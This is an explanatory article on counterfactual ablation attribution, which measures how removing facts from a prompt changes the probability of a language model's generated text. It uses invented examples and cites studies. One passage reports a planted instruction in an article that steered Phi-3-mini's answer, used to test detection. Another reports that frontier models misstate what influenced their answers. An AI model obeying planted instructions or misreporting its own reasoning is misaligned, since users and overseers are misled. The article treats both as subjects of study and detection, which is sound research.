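# Counterfactual ablation attribution: scoring how facts in the context affect what a language model generates

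## What it means for a fact in the prompt to contribute to a generated step

Counterfactual ablation attribution is a method for finding which parts of a prompt led a language model to write a particular piece of text. An analyst removes part of the prompt, reruns the model on the rest, and measures how much less probable the original text becomes. The method matters most for systems that retrieve documents and answer from them, because readers can't tell from the answer alone which documents, if any, it came from.

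A small example will serve throughout. Its facts and its numbers are invented. The prompt holds a question about the career of a Dr Lind, along with three context facts, meaning pieces of the prompt that an analyst can take out one by one:

- Fact A: Dr Lind was born in 1950.
- Fact B: Dr Lind joined the institute in 1985.
- Fact C: The institute is in Oslo.

The model writes, "Dr Lind was 35 when she joined." This sentence is the step, the stretch of generated text to explain. A human reader can get 35 by subtracting 1950 from 1985 (ignoring whether her birthday had passed) and doesn't need the mention of Oslo. The model may have done the same subtraction, or it may have reproduced the age from a biography of Dr Lind in its training data.

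### How a model gives a step its probability

Most language models are autoregressive: they produce text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each position the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, based on the prompt and on whatever it has written so far. The system picks one token, adds it to the text, and repeats. The probability of a whole step is therefore a product, with one factor for each of its tokens t₁ to tₙ:

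P(step) = P(t₁ given the prompt) × P(t₂ given the prompt and t₁) × … × P(tₙ given the prompt and t₁ to tₙ₋₁)

*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) uses this definition for a full response. To explain one sentence from the middle of a response, it counts the earlier sentences as part of the model's input.

Suppose, for simplicity, that every word of the step about Dr Lind is one token. The invented probabilities could look like this:

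| Word | All three facts present | Fact A removed |
|---|---|---|
| Dr | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Lind | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| was | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 35 | 0.80 | 0.02 |
| when | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| she | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| joined | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Whole step (product) | 0.40 | 0.01 |
| Log-probability of the step | −0.92 | −4.61 |

The last row holds the natural logarithm of the row above it. Researchers prefer logarithms because products of probabilities shrink very quickly. A sentence of 40 tokens, each with a probability of 0.8, has a probability of about 0.00013, even though every token is likely. Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition, so the log-probability of a step is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. Zero means certainty, and more negative values mean less likely text. A difference between two log-probabilities corresponds to a ratio between the probabilities, so the fall from −0.92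 to −4.61 means that the step has become 40 times less likely.

To fill in the right-hand column, the analyst puts the existing sentence after the shortened prompt and runs the model once over the combined text, without generating anything new. This run, called a forward pass, gives next-token probabilities at every position, so the analyst can read off the probability of "Dr" after the shortened prompt, then of "Lind" after "Dr", and so on to the end of the sentence. These probabilities measure how well the existing sentence fits the shortened prompt, not what the model would generate from that prompt.

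In the table, the whole loss falls on "35" because only that word depends on the birth year. With a real model, every number would shift a little.

### Causing a step and supporting it

Research on language models has used "attribution" in two senses. Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023) named them corroborative and contributive attribution in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*.

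Corroborative attribution identifies the sources that support a statement. A source supports a statement if it contains the statement word for word, paraphrases it, or logically entails it. This depends only on the two texts, so the same sources would support the statement if a different model had written it.

Contributive attribution identifies the sources that caused the model to write a statement, so it depends on the model. Worledge and colleagues formally defined it with training data in mind, assessing a source's importance to a model by comparison with a second model trained without that source. In an appendix, they propose a different counterfactual for sources in the prompt, which is what the model would have produced if the source had not been there. This version is far easier to test because it requires no retraining, and Cohen-Wang and colleagues adopted it.

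The two kinds of attribution agree on the step about Dr Lind's age. A and B together support it, and by the invented numbers at least one of them, A, also helped cause it. The two kinds differ when a model misreads a fact. Suppose the model goes on to write "The institute opened in 1985", when it opened in 1962. The year 1985 comes from fact B, which gives the year Dr Lind arrived and has no bearing on when the institute opened. Without B, the model would have been unlikely to write 1985, so B caused the false sentence but does not support it.

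A search for supporting sources would find none in this case. That would warn the reader that the sentence lacks support, but it wouldn't show where the mistake began. Contributive attribution leads to fact B, and anyone who rereads fact B will see the mix-up. Cohen-Wang and colleagues make this argument for studying causes, and they also tested it. They picked out the context sentences that had contributed most to an answer, showed the model only those, and had it judge whether the answer was correct. On 1,000 questions from each of two question-answering datasets, Llama-3-8B, a small open model, distinguished right answers from wrong ones substantially better this way than when it saw the whole context. An answer is therefore suspect when the sentences that contributed most to it do not support it.

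A source can also support a statement that it did nothing to cause. Wallat and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, illustrate this with a document which states that Berlin is the capital of Germany. A model that learned this in training can write "Berlin" from memory, look for a document that agrees, and cite it. The citation is correct, and the document made no difference to the answer. Their term for this is post-rationalization. ("RAG" is retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system fetches documents and the model answers from them.)

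It is harder to establish how often this happens. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated a probe from Wallat and colleagues. The model answers a question from five passages and ends each sentence with a citation. The experimenters then copy four words from one of those sentences into a passage that the sentence did not cite, and run the model again. In one case, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with about 7 billion parameters, correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker and cited the article on him. When the experimenters added four words from that sentence to the end of a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model cited the plot summary instead.

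On three datasets built from Wikipedia, the citation followed the planted words in 9 to 15 per cent of cases, compared with 3 per cent on a fourth dataset built from web pages. These figures show that a few matching words can change a citation, but they are weaker evidence about what influenced the answer itself. The article on Ledger may well have shaped the sentence even though the citation later moved. Removing the article would test this directly.

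### The counterfactual question

In counterfactual ablation attribution, a fact in the prompt contributes to a generated step if the model would have been less likely to write that step without the fact. In the invented example, removing fact A makes the step about Dr Lind's age 40 times less likely. Removing fact C, which mentions Oslo, should hardly change the step's probability, leaving it at about 0.40.

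The question is how much a fact changes the likelihood of the exact words the model wrote. Whether the model would have given a different answer without the fact is a related but separate question. Worledge and colleagues illustrate the difference with the diameter of the moon. Suppose a model answers "3,475 kilometers", and after a source is removed it answers "3,475,000 meters", which is the same claim in different words. If it instead answers "At least 3,000 kilometers", it no longer makes the original claim. A measure based on probability can show a large change in either case, so they recommend that researchers also compare what the two outputs mean.

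Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Use That?*, follow that second route. They give the model a question and a piece of outside information that points to a known answer, such as a user's suggestion. If the model gives that answer, they remove the information and collect four new answers. The information counts as influential if at most one of the four still matches, and as non-influential if three or four do. If exactly two match, they leave the case unscored. This rule ignores differences in phrasing and needs no access to token probabilities, but it misses cases where a suggestion makes the model somewhat more confident in an answer it would have given anyway. Measuring the log-probability of the original step detects such partial effects, but the result then depends on that step's exact wording.

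On present evidence, a model's own account of what it relied on is a poor substitute for the removal test, unless the model has been trained to give such accounts. Zhou and colleagues asked eleven frontier models what had influenced their answers and used the removal test to judge the accuracy of their replies. Nine of the models credited an influential suggestion in only 1 to 31 per cent of cases. GPT-5 mini and GPT-5.5 did so in 71 and 55 per cent of cases, but they also credited suggestions that had made no difference, in 65 and 23 per cent of cases. When the researchers fine-tuned four open models on labels from the removal test, the models' statements about their own answers became considerably more accurate.

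Answering the counterfactual question does not show whether the step is true. Fact B would rightly get a high score for the false sentence about the institute's opening. *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of whether answers rest on the prompt or on prior knowledge, reports that mismatches in attribution raise the risk of error by 30 to 70 per cent, but that a correct attribution does not guarantee a correct answer.

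### Where the idea comes from

*Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) traces this reasoning to John Stuart Mill's method of difference, which compares two cases that are alike in every respect but one. The paper identifies the same principle in 26 existing methods for explaining machine-learning models, including the widely used LIME and SHAP. The methods differ in how they remove an input, which model behaviour they track, and how they turn changes in that behaviour into a score for each input.

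In language processing, Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016) stated the idea early and clearly in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*. They studied classifiers, including some that sort sentences from film reviews by how positive they are. They erased one word at a time and computed the relative change in the log-likelihood of the correct label. As expected, "masterpiece" and "dreadful" had among the highest scores. Some words had negative scores, meaning the classifier did better without them. One was "bonehead" in "the smartest bonehead comedy of the summer", which is strong praise.

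A classifier chooses from a short list of labels, and Li and colleagues knew which label was correct. Generated text has no such list, and often there is no correct answer to compare it with. To extend the method to generation, the analyst tracks the probability of what the model actually wrote instead of the probability of the correct label. Because the analyst can do this whether the model was right or wrong, the method is also suitable for tracing mistakes.

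*ContextCite* set out this problem in general form in 2024, under the name context attribution, and gave a way to estimate the scores from a limited number of random ablations. Sarti and co-authors had already ablated context for generated text in a 2023 study, which compared the predictions of translation models with and without context. Cohen-Wang and colleagues cite that study in *ContextCite*, along with a concurrent extension of it to retrieval-augmented generation.

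### One model, one prompt, one step

A score from this method applies only to the situation in which it was measured, including the particular model. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, tested this by fine-tuning three open models on cybersecurity documents and giving them questions whose context included passages from those documents. They ranked the passages by attribution score before and after the fine-tuning, using four attribution methods. Agreement between the two rankings was only 0.34 to 0.56, on a scale that gives most weight to the top places and on which 1 means identical rankings. The questions and passages were the same both times, so the difference was in how much of the material the models had already learned.

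Trinh and colleagues conclude that "contribute" can mean either that the text of a passage affected the response or that the knowledge in the passage did. Removing the passage tests the effect of its text. If Dr Lind's age is in the model's memory as well as in the prompt, deleting fact A removes the sentence but not the knowledge.

A fact's contribution also depends on the rest of the prompt. If the prompt also said that Dr Lind turned 40 in 1990, fact A would matter much less to the same step, even though its wording hadn't changed. The score is also specific to the step. Fact C has no effect on the step that gives Dr Lind's age, but it could be decisive for a later sentence about where she worked. The text just before the step also affects the score, because the analyst normally holds it fixed. If the model had opened its answer with "Born in 1950, Dr Lind trained as a chemist", it could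 still read the birth year there after fact A was removed from the prompt.

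## Choosing the facts, the step and the way of removing

Before scoring, the analyst has to divide the prompt into facts, choose which stretch of output to explain, and decide how to remove a fact. These decisions are easier in the Dr Lind example than in most real documents, because each fact in the example is one short sentence that makes sense by itself. The same passage can get a high score under one set of decisions and a low score under another.

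### How large a fact should be

Cohen-Wang and colleagues allow any part of the context to count as one removable piece, whether a document, a paragraph, a sentence or a single word, depending on the application. In most of their experiments they use sentences, which standard software can find automatically.

Testing large pieces takes few ablations. If a system has retrieved five documents, five ablations are enough to test the effect of removing each one, and the remaining documents stay intact each time. But the results are coarse. If facts A, B and C formed one paragraph with one score, nobody could tell from that score that the mention of Oslo had no effect.

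Using sentences as the facts gives more detail but takes more computation, since removing each fact once takes one forward pass per fact. In the datasets that Cohen-Wang and colleagues used, news articles averaged 32 sentences. The Wikipedia articles in one question-answering dataset averaged 166, and the longest had 872.

Removing single words gives the finest detail. Removing only "1950" would show that the year matters and the rest of the sentence doesn't. But this takes even more forward passes, and it leaves an incomplete sentence in the context, "Dr Lind was born in." If the step becomes less likely, the incomplete sentence may be part of the reason.

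Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2025) score pieces of different sizes in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*. They first score large pieces, such as sentences. They split a piece into phrases or words only if its score passes a threshold and ranks among the highest, and then score the new mixture of large and small pieces. This resembles a binary search and uses few model runs on text that seems not to matter. They also exclude some text from removal, including punctuation and the fixed instructions around the document.

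Sentence boundaries don't always match the boundaries of facts. Removing "Dr Lind, who was born in 1950, joined the institute in 1985" takes away both dates, so the sentence's score can't show which of them the model used. A single score can also hide opposing influences. In "Dr Lind was born in 1950, although the staff register has 1955", the first half makes an age of 35 more likely and the second half makes it less likely, but the sentence's score gives only the net effect. If that effect is small, a search that splits only high-scoring pieces will never score the two halves separately.

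The reverse problem arises when one fact is split across two sentences, as in "Dr Lind's brother was born in 1948. She is two years younger." Neither sentence gives her birth year without the other. Removing either one makes the age of 35 much less likely, so each gets nearly the full drop as its score, and adding up the scores counts the same fact twice. It is better to treat the pair as one fact.

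An analyst can also score small pieces and report larger ones. *Tokengeist* (Tang, Barke and Agarwal, 2026) traces statements in long conversations with AI agents back to earlier turns. It scores individual sentences, then gives each turn the score of its highest-scoring sentence. Similarly, when Cohen-Wang and colleagues used scores to select from sets of short documents, they kept every document that contained a top-scoring sentence, so that the model would have a more complete context.

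Researchers have not settled which size is best. Tang and colleagues compared sentences with single words on about 120 steps, but only for scores based on attention weights. Sentences did clearly better with a method that simply averages the weights, while words did better with one that repeatedly samples parts of the context. They also point to one study in which citations for parts of sentences made claims easier to verify, and another in which finer citations could reduce quality by breaking up useful context.

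Readers don't seem to have a strong preference either. Monteiro Paes and colleagues surveyed 88 machine-learning practitioners and found that 56 per cent preferred a mixture of sentences and phrases and 44 per cent preferred sentences alone, a difference that was not statistically significant. For ablation, whole sentences are a sensible starting point because deleting one usually leaves grammatical text. The analyst can then split sentences that contain several facts and merge sentences that share one.

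### Which words to explain

The step can be any unbroken run of generated tokens. Explaining a whole answer is simplest, but different parts of an answer often depend on different facts, and a single score per fact combines that fact's effects on every part.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues found a case of this when they planted instructions in articles and checked whether attribution scores would reveal them. In an article about the pool player Yukio Akakariyama, they inserted an order to talk about 10-ball, a form of pool. Phi-3-mini, a small open model, answered that he was famous for his achievements in 10-ball, but the rest of its answer still drew on the article. The planted sentence ranked in the top three but not first, and Cohen-Wang and colleagues link such misses to how little the answer had changed. If the step had been only the words "10-ball", the planted sentence would probably have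 ranked first, because the rest of the answer would not have counted.

In the invented example of Dr Lind, removing fact A lowers the log-probability of "35" by 3.69. Suppose "35" is part of a 100-token answer, and removing the fact also lowers the log-probability of each of the other 99 tokens by 0.02. Those 99 small drops add up to 1.98, more than half the drop at "35". Monteiro Paes and colleagues, who explain whole outputs, average the log-probability over the tokens instead of adding it up. This makes long and short outputs easier to compare, but if only "35" changed, the average drop would be only about 0.04.

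Scoring one sentence at a time, as Cohen-Wang and colleagues do in their main tests, avoids most of this dilution, but a single sentence still contains wording that makes no difference to its claim. Monteiro Paes and colleagues illustrate their method with the question of where Beyoncé was born. The model first answers "She was born and raised in Houston". After they remove the words "and raised" and the end of the sentence from the context, it answers "She was born in Houston". Both answers give the same birthplace, but the similarity score in the illustration falls from 1.0 to 0.4, so the method credits the removed text for a change in phrasing.

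The narrowest option is to score only the tokens that carry the claim, such as "35". Tang and colleagues had a language model pick steps of roughly this kind from agents' conversations, favouring specific statements such as dates, amounts and ID numbers. A narrower step keeps irrelevant wording out of the score, but it also means holding more of the model's own preceding text fixed, and that text may repeat the fact.

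A narrow step also limits what the score can explain. In the Beyoncé illustration, the model replies "Not in the context" when the sentence about Houston is removed. If a model reacted the same way to a missing birth year, it would be unlikely to begin its answer with "Dr Lind was". Scoring only "35" would miss that change, because the words before it are taken as given. Scoring "35" can help explain why the model wrote 35 instead of some other age, but an analyst who wants to know why it gave an age at all has to score the sentence from its first word.

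### Ways of taking a fact away

Covert and colleagues treat the removal rule as part of the definition of an explanation, so a method that doesn't specify its rule is incomplete. The methods they compare set pixels to zero, blur them, average over values that a missing input might have had, or train a separate model without that input. Each way of removing a fact from a prompt likewise creates a different counterfactual prompt, so two analysts who remove the same fact in different ways are measuring different things, even if they score the same step.

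The most direct way to remove a fact is to delete it and join up the remaining text, as both Cohen-Wang and colleagues and Monteiro Paes and colleagues do. The counterfactual prompt is then a document that never contained the fact, as the counterfactual question requires. But deletion also shortens the prompt, moves every later token towards the start, and puts sentences next to each other that were previously separated. A phrase such as "for the same reason" may then appear to refer to the wrong sentence.

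Deleting a fact also differs from leaving its content unknown. Covert and colleagues argue that the only removal rule consistent with the standard axioms of probability is to average over the values the missing input could have had, given the other inputs. For fact A, this would mean keeping a sentence about Dr Lind's birth and averaging over many possible years, whereas deletion produces a biography with no birth year.

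A placeholder comes closer to representing an unknown value. Cohen-Wang and colleagues mention it as an alternative to deletion. The analyst replaces the fact with a marker such as "[removed]", and if the marker has as many tokens as the fact, all later tokens keep their positions. The visible gap can itself influence the model and may make its output more cautious, because something relevant seems to be missing. A neutral sentence about the weather would avoid this, but it would add content of its own.

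To make replacements more natural, Monteiro Paes and colleagues masked words and had BERT, an older language model that can fill gaps in a text, supply others that fit. So far they have seen no measurable benefit over a fixed replacement such as an empty string. Fluent replacements also risk putting a false fact in the prompt, such as 1948 instead of 1950, which tests something different from removing the fact.

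Another option is to leave the text in place and stop the model from reading it. Language models draw on earlier tokens through a mechanism called attention, and the attention mask determines which tokens are available to it. Tang and colleagues block a sentence by setting its part of the mask to zero. This keeps the step at the same token positions in every run and the scores comparable with those from their attention-based methods. However, the model then processes a text with a gap in it, which a user could not produce by typing a prompt.

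The block has to apply to every later token, including those outside the step. Otherwise the model could still use fact A while processing fact B, and the birth year could reach the step through fact B. Blocking also requires access to the model's internals, while deletion and placeholders work with any model that reports the probabilities of given text.

The table shows what each method does to the example if fact A is the first sentence and fact B reads "She joined in 1985".

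| | Deletion | Placeholder | Blocked attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the model can read | "She joined in 1985. The institute is in Oslo." | "[removed] She joined in 1985. The institute is in Oslo." | The same words as after deletion, with a gap before them |
| Positions of later tokens | Move towards the start | Stay the same if the placeholder has as many tokens as the fact | Stay the same |
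| Length of the prompt | Shorter | The same if the token counts match | The same, with fewer readable tokens |
| Grammar | Intact after removal of a whole sentence | Depends on the placeholder | Intact after removal of a whole sentence |
| Whom "she" refers to | Lost | Lost, unless the placeholder names Dr Lind | Lost |

### When other sentences depend on the missing one

None of these methods by itself solves the problem shown in the last row of the table. With fact B worded this way, deleting fact A removes both the birth year and the name that "she" refers to. The question still mentions Dr Lind, so the model may still connect "she" to her, but the context gives weaker evidence that she joined in 1985. Losing the birth year and losing the name both make the step "Dr Lind was 35 when she joined" less likely, and the score combines the two effects.

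Suppose the model also writes "Dr Lind joined in 1985", which has nothing to do with her birth year. Deleting fact A could still halve this step's probability, say from 0.60 to 0.30, because the pronoun in the remaining text no longer makes clear who joined. The score correctly shows that the sentence helped the model, but it would be misleading to take it as evidence that the model used the birth year.

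The most reliable remedy is to make each fact self-contained, so that fact B reads "Dr Lind joined the institute in 1985". It is best to do this before the model answers, because rewriting later changes the prompt the analyst is trying to explain. If the answer already exists, the analyst should at least check that the model gives the step about the same probability after the complete rewritten prompt as after the original. A language model can do the rewriting. Cohen-Wang and colleagues used one for a related task, merging each question and its short answer into a self-contained statement before checking it.

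A document's title can sometimes preserve the reference. One dataset in *ContextCite* consists of short, titled documents, and Cohen-Wang and colleagues kept each title in the prompt as long as at least one sentence of its document remained. Under the title "Dr Lind", the sentence "She joined in 1985" would still be clear. If there is no title, the analyst can replace fact A with a sentence that keeps the name but drops the year, such as "Dr Lind is a researcher."

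To check for the effects of changes in length and position, the analyst can use a different test: delete a neutral sentence of the same length from a nearby place and measure how much the step's log-probability falls. Suppose the prompt also contains a sentence about the institute's canteen. If deleting it lowers the step's log-probability by 0.2, while deleting fact A lowers it by 3.69, the shorter prompt explains little of the drop. If deleting the canteen sentence lowers it by 2, fact A's score deserves much less trust. Several such controls are better than one, since no sentence is perfectly neutral. These controls won't reveal the problem with "she", because no other sentence refers back to the canteen.

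### Whether shortened prompts are too unusual to trust

A model learns from complete inputs, so any removal method can produce a prompt unlike any in its training data. The model may behave erratically on such a prompt, and a drop in probability could then be due mostly to the prompt's strangeness rather than the missing fact.

This is a serious worry for image classifiers. A typical classifier needs a value for every pixel, so an analyst can't simply delete part of a photograph. Covert and colleagues list methods that black out the part, blur it or use a generative model to replace it. A photograph with a black rectangle across the middle is unlike most of the images a classifier learns from, so the rectangle may affect the output more than the loss of what it covers.

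Language models are better suited to having facts removed, because they accept texts of different lengths and are trained on texts that vary in what they include. For example, only some biographies give a birth year. Retrieval systems also supply the model with different passages for each question. A prompt without fact A is therefore an ordinary prompt, and the model's response to it should be as dependable as its response to any other.

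This reply is convincing when the analyst removes one self-contained sentence or one retrieved document. It is weaker for single words, whose removal often leaves ungrammatical text, and for blocked attention, which creates gaps that ordinary text doesn't have. It is also weaker when many facts are removed at once. To save model runs, Cohen-Wang and colleagues remove random combinations of sentences, drawing every combination with equal probability, so on average half the context disappears. In one of their examples, the context has 98 sentences, so a typical ablation leaves about 49 scattered sentences, and few training documents look like that.

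Monteiro Paes and colleagues keep their shortened prompts closer to the original by limiting how many pieces they remove at once. They compared their method with an existing version of LIME that has no such limit, using the same pieces and the same number of model runs. For news summaries written by a small model, removing the pieces their method ranked highest lowered the probability more than removing the ones LIME ranked highest. This is encouraging, but removing fewer pieces at a time also makes it easier to tell which of them caused a drop, so the result doesn't prove that unusual prompts were the problem.

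An analyst who relies on large random ablations can check the most important results by deleting each top-scoring fact alone from the full prompt. If the step stays just as likely, the high score may have come from the fragmented prompts, or another fact in the prompt may contain the same information.

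## Scoring the removal of one fact

The simplest ablation score compares the probability of a step after the full prompt with its probability after the prompt without one fact. For a fact f, the leave-one-out score is

score(f) = log P(step given all facts, the question and the text so far) − log P(step given the same without f)

The text so far is what the model wrote before the step, and it is the same in both terms. *AttriBoT* (Liu, Kandpal and Raffel, 2024) defines the score this way for a whole response and describes it as perhaps the easiest notion of importance to interpret. Scoring the three facts about Dr Lind takes four forward passes, one with the full prompt and one with each fact removed.

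### The score for Dr Lind's age

Suppose a second model also writes "Dr Lind was 35 when she joined" and assigns it a higher probability than the first model did. The numbers are again invented.

| Prompt | Probability of the step | Log-probability | Score of the missing fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three facts | 0.60 | −0.51 | |
| Without A (born in 1950) | 0.03 | −3.51 | 3.00 |
| Without B (joined in 1985) | 0.06 | −2.81 | 2.30 |
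| Without C (institute in Oslo) | 0.58 | −0.54 | 0.03 |

Raising e (about 2.718) to the power of a fact's score gives the factor by which the step becomes less probable without that fact. Fact A's score of 3.00 means the step is about 20 times less probable without it. The step is 10 times less probable without fact B, and only 1.03 times less probable without fact C. A score of 0.69 means that removing the fact halves the probability. Cohen-Wang and colleagues use this threshold when they count the relevant sources for a statement, including a source if its removal changes the probability by a factor of at least two. Facts A and B are well above the threshold, and fact C is far below it.

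The scores are not additive. Adding 3.00 and 2.30 does not give the effect of removing A and B together, because the same subtraction requires both.

A negative score means that removing the fact makes the step more probable. Suppose the prompt also contained a fact D, "The staff register gives Dr Lind's year of birth as 1955", which lowered the probability of the step, writing 35, to 0.45. Removing D would raise it back to 0.60, so D would score log 0.45 − log 0.60, or −0.29.

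Researchers treat negative scores differently depending on what they want to know. Trinh and colleagues set them to zero and divide each remaining score by the total, which turns the scores into shares. In the example, A would get 56 per cent, B 43 per cent and C 1 per cent. Shares are easy to compare, but they hide how large the scores were. If the three scores were 0.03, 0.02 and 0.00, the first fact would get 60 per cent of the credit for a step that hardly depended on any of them. Jiang, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know Which Words Steer Their Reasoning?*, keep only the size of each score, because a change in either direction shows that the response depends on the removed word. This works for finding influence of any kind, but an analyst who wants to know what led the model to write 35 needs the sign. Without it, fact D would look like a minor reason for the answer.

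Scores from two models are hard to compare even for the same prompt and step. *On Measuring Context Utilization in Document-Level MT Systems* (2024) uses a related score for the whole context in machine translation. It warns against comparing this score between models of different sizes, because those models have learned different probability distributions.

One can also score a fact by adding it. *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (2026), a benchmark for tracing the behaviour of AI agents to earlier parts of their records, tests both methods. Its incremental score measures the effect of each component as it enters the record, while its leave-one-out score measures the effect of removing the component from the complete record. The two scores can differ considerably. For example, if fact A comes first, adding it may have little effect on the step about Dr Lind's age, because the context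 doesn't yet include when she joined.

### Probability, log-probability and logit

The score could also be a difference between probabilities or between logits. The logit of a probability p is log(p / (1 − p)), the logarithm of the odds. It ranges from minus infinity to plus infinity and is zero at p = 0.5. The table below shows the scores on all three scales for the facts about Dr Lind and for two more invented cases.

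| Removal | Fall in probability | Difference in probability | Difference in log-probability | Difference in logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact A | 0.60 to 0.03 | 0.57 | 3.00 | 3.88 |
| Fact B | 0.60 to 0.06 | 0.54 | 2.30 | 3.16 |
| Fact C | 0.60 to 0.58 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.08 |
| A fact behind a nearly certain word | 0.999 to 0.99 | 0.009 | 0.009 | 2.31 |
| A fact behind an unlikely sentence | 0.01 to 0.0001 | 0.0099 | 4.61 | 4.62 |

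For a single step, all three scales rank the facts in the same order, because every fact has the same starting probability and the one whose removal leaves the lowest probability ranks first. The scales differ in how far apart they place the facts and in which of two steps has the larger drop.

The nearly certain word shows the sharpest disagreement. In log-probability its loss of 0.009 is smaller than the score of fact C, which looks like no effect at all. In logit it is 2.31, because the chance that the model writes something else has risen tenfold, from 0.1 to 1 per cent. Both descriptions are correct. The log-probability score answers how much less likely the written words have become, and for a word that was almost certain to appear the answer is "hardly at all". The logit score also responds to the growth of the alternatives. If p is the probability with the fact and q the probability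 without it, then

difference in logit = log(p / q) + log((1 − q) / (1 − p))

The first term is the leave-one-out score, and the second is the increase in the log probability of writing anything else. For long steps, the second term is close to zero. A sentence of 40 tokens often has a probability far below 0.01 with or without the fact, so 1 − p and 1 − q are both close to 1 and the two scales give nearly the same score, as in the last row. The choice of scale therefore matters mainly for single words and short, predictable phrases.

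Logit differences also need careful interpretation when probabilities are close to 1. A fall in probability from 0.9999 to 0.999 gives a difference of 2.30, although a small side effect of shortening the prompt could easily cause it.

The scale matters more when the analyst fits a model to many ablations at once. Cohen-Wang and colleagues fit a linear model to logits because a linear model of probabilities can predict values below 0 or above 1. Monteiro Paes and colleagues use log-probabilities, partly because these tend to respond more linearly to the input than probabilities do. For removing one fact at a time, log-probability is the natural default because a difference in log-probabilities can be read as a ratio of probabilities, and the score of a long step is the sum of its tokens' scores.

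### Adding up or averaging over tokens

The step's log-probability is a sum over tokens, so the analyst can split each score into one part per token and see where the drop occurs. The table shows this split for the second model, treating each word as one token.

| Word | Without A | Without B | Without C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dr | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Lind | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| was | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
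| 35 | 2.90 | 1.79 | 0.00 |
| when | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| she | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| joined | 0.00 | 0.51 | 0.01 |
| Sum | 3.00 | 2.30 | 0.03 |
| Average per token | 0.43 | 0.33 | below 0.01 |

Nearly all of fact A's score comes from "35". Fact B also affects "joined", which makes sense because B is the sentence that mentions joining. Neither the total of 2.30 nor the average can show this. An average of 0.43 would suggest that every word became about 1.5 times less likely without fact A, but five of the seven did not change. A profile also reveals cancellation, where a fact makes one word of the step more likely and another less likely, so its total is near zero.

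Sarti, Chrupała and colleagues (2023) start from such a profile in *Quantifying the Plausibility of Context Reliance in Neural Machine Translation*. They let a model translate a sentence with the preceding sentences in view, then run the same translation through the model without them and compare the two runs token by token. Only for tokens on which the runs differ markedly do they look for the context words that explain the difference. In their example, the model translates a question about whether some people are at the hotel as "Sont-elles à l'hôtel?", with the feminine "they". Without the context it would write "Ils sont à l'hôtel?", with the masculine. The token to investigate is "elles", because it carries the gender. But "Sont" may lose probability too, merely because the model would have ordered the sentence differently. An analyst can tell these two effects apart by looking at the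 profile, but not from a single number for the sentence.

Many methods nevertheless report one number per step, and most of them average over tokens. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) defines a step's log-probability as a sum but divides it by the number of tokens to compute scores. *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* and Jiang and colleagues also average, while Liu and colleagues use the log-probability of the whole response, which is a sum.

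Averaging doesn't affect the ranking of the facts for one step, because it divides every score by the same number. It does affect comparisons between steps and the meaning of any threshold. Jiang and colleagues treat a prompt word as influential if removing it changes the average log-probability by at least 0.1 per token. For a step of seven tokens, that is a total change of 0.7, which is almost exactly the factor of two in probability that Cohen-Wang and colleagues use. For a response of 200 tokens, the total is 20, a factor of nearly 500 million. A fact that decides one word of a long response can easily fall below this threshold.

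Averages are more informative over short stretches of text. Bouke (2026), in *Sentence-Level Context Sensitivity as a Training-Free Detector of Unsupported Content*, tested this while looking for sentences that the retrieved documents don't support. A supported sentence should lose more probability than an unsupported one when the documents are removed. Bouke averaged the drop per token over each sentence and over the whole answer, then compared how well the two averages separated unsupported sentences from supported ones. Each was scored by the chance that a random unsupported sentence looks more suspicious than a random supported one, so guessing would score 0.5. On RAGTruth, a dataset in which people have marked the unsupported passages, sentence averages scored 0.745 and answer averages 0.690. Sentence averages also did better on the two other datasets. An answer's average gives all its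 sentences the same score, so it can't show which of them are unsupported.

### The written step and the words the model might have written

The leave-one-out score follows only the text that the model wrote. Removing a fact also changes the probabilities of everything it could have written instead, and researchers often measure that wider change with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. At one position in the text, let P(v) be the probability of token v with all the facts, and Q(v) its probability without fact f. Then

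KL = sum over every token v in the vocabulary of P(v) × [log P(v) − log Q(v)]

The expression in square brackets is the leave-one-out score that token v would get if the model had written it. So the KL divergence is the average of the leave-one-out scores of all possible next tokens, weighted by each token's probability given the full prompt.

One of the two measures can be zero when the other is large. Suppose that with a fact present, the model gives "35" a probability of 0.50, "34" 0.45 and "36" 0.05, and that removing the fact swaps the probabilities of "34" and "36". If the model wrote "35", the fact scores zero on the measure based only on the written answer, because the probability of "35" stays at 0.50. The KL divergence is 0.88, because it also includes the shift between the two ages that the model did not write.

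The reverse happens with unlikely words. Suppose the model mistakenly writes "53", which had a probability of 0.01 with a certain fact in the context and would have had 0.001 without it. The fact made the mistake ten times more likely and scores 2.30. The KL divergence is only about 0.014, because the mistake had so little probability even with the fact present. An analyst tracing a particular mistake needs the score of the written step. KL divergence is better for measuring how much a fact matters at that point in the text, whichever word the model writes. It is never negative, so it cannot show whether the fact made the written word more or less likely.

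Jiang and colleagues removed single words from chains of reasoning and measured the change with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric measure related to KL divergence that compares both distributions with their average and never exceeds 0.69. They point out that a large divergence may come only from changes in the probabilities of tokens unrelated to the word actually written. They therefore also required that the removal change the model's most likely next word, and that the word actually written be the most likely one before or after the removal.

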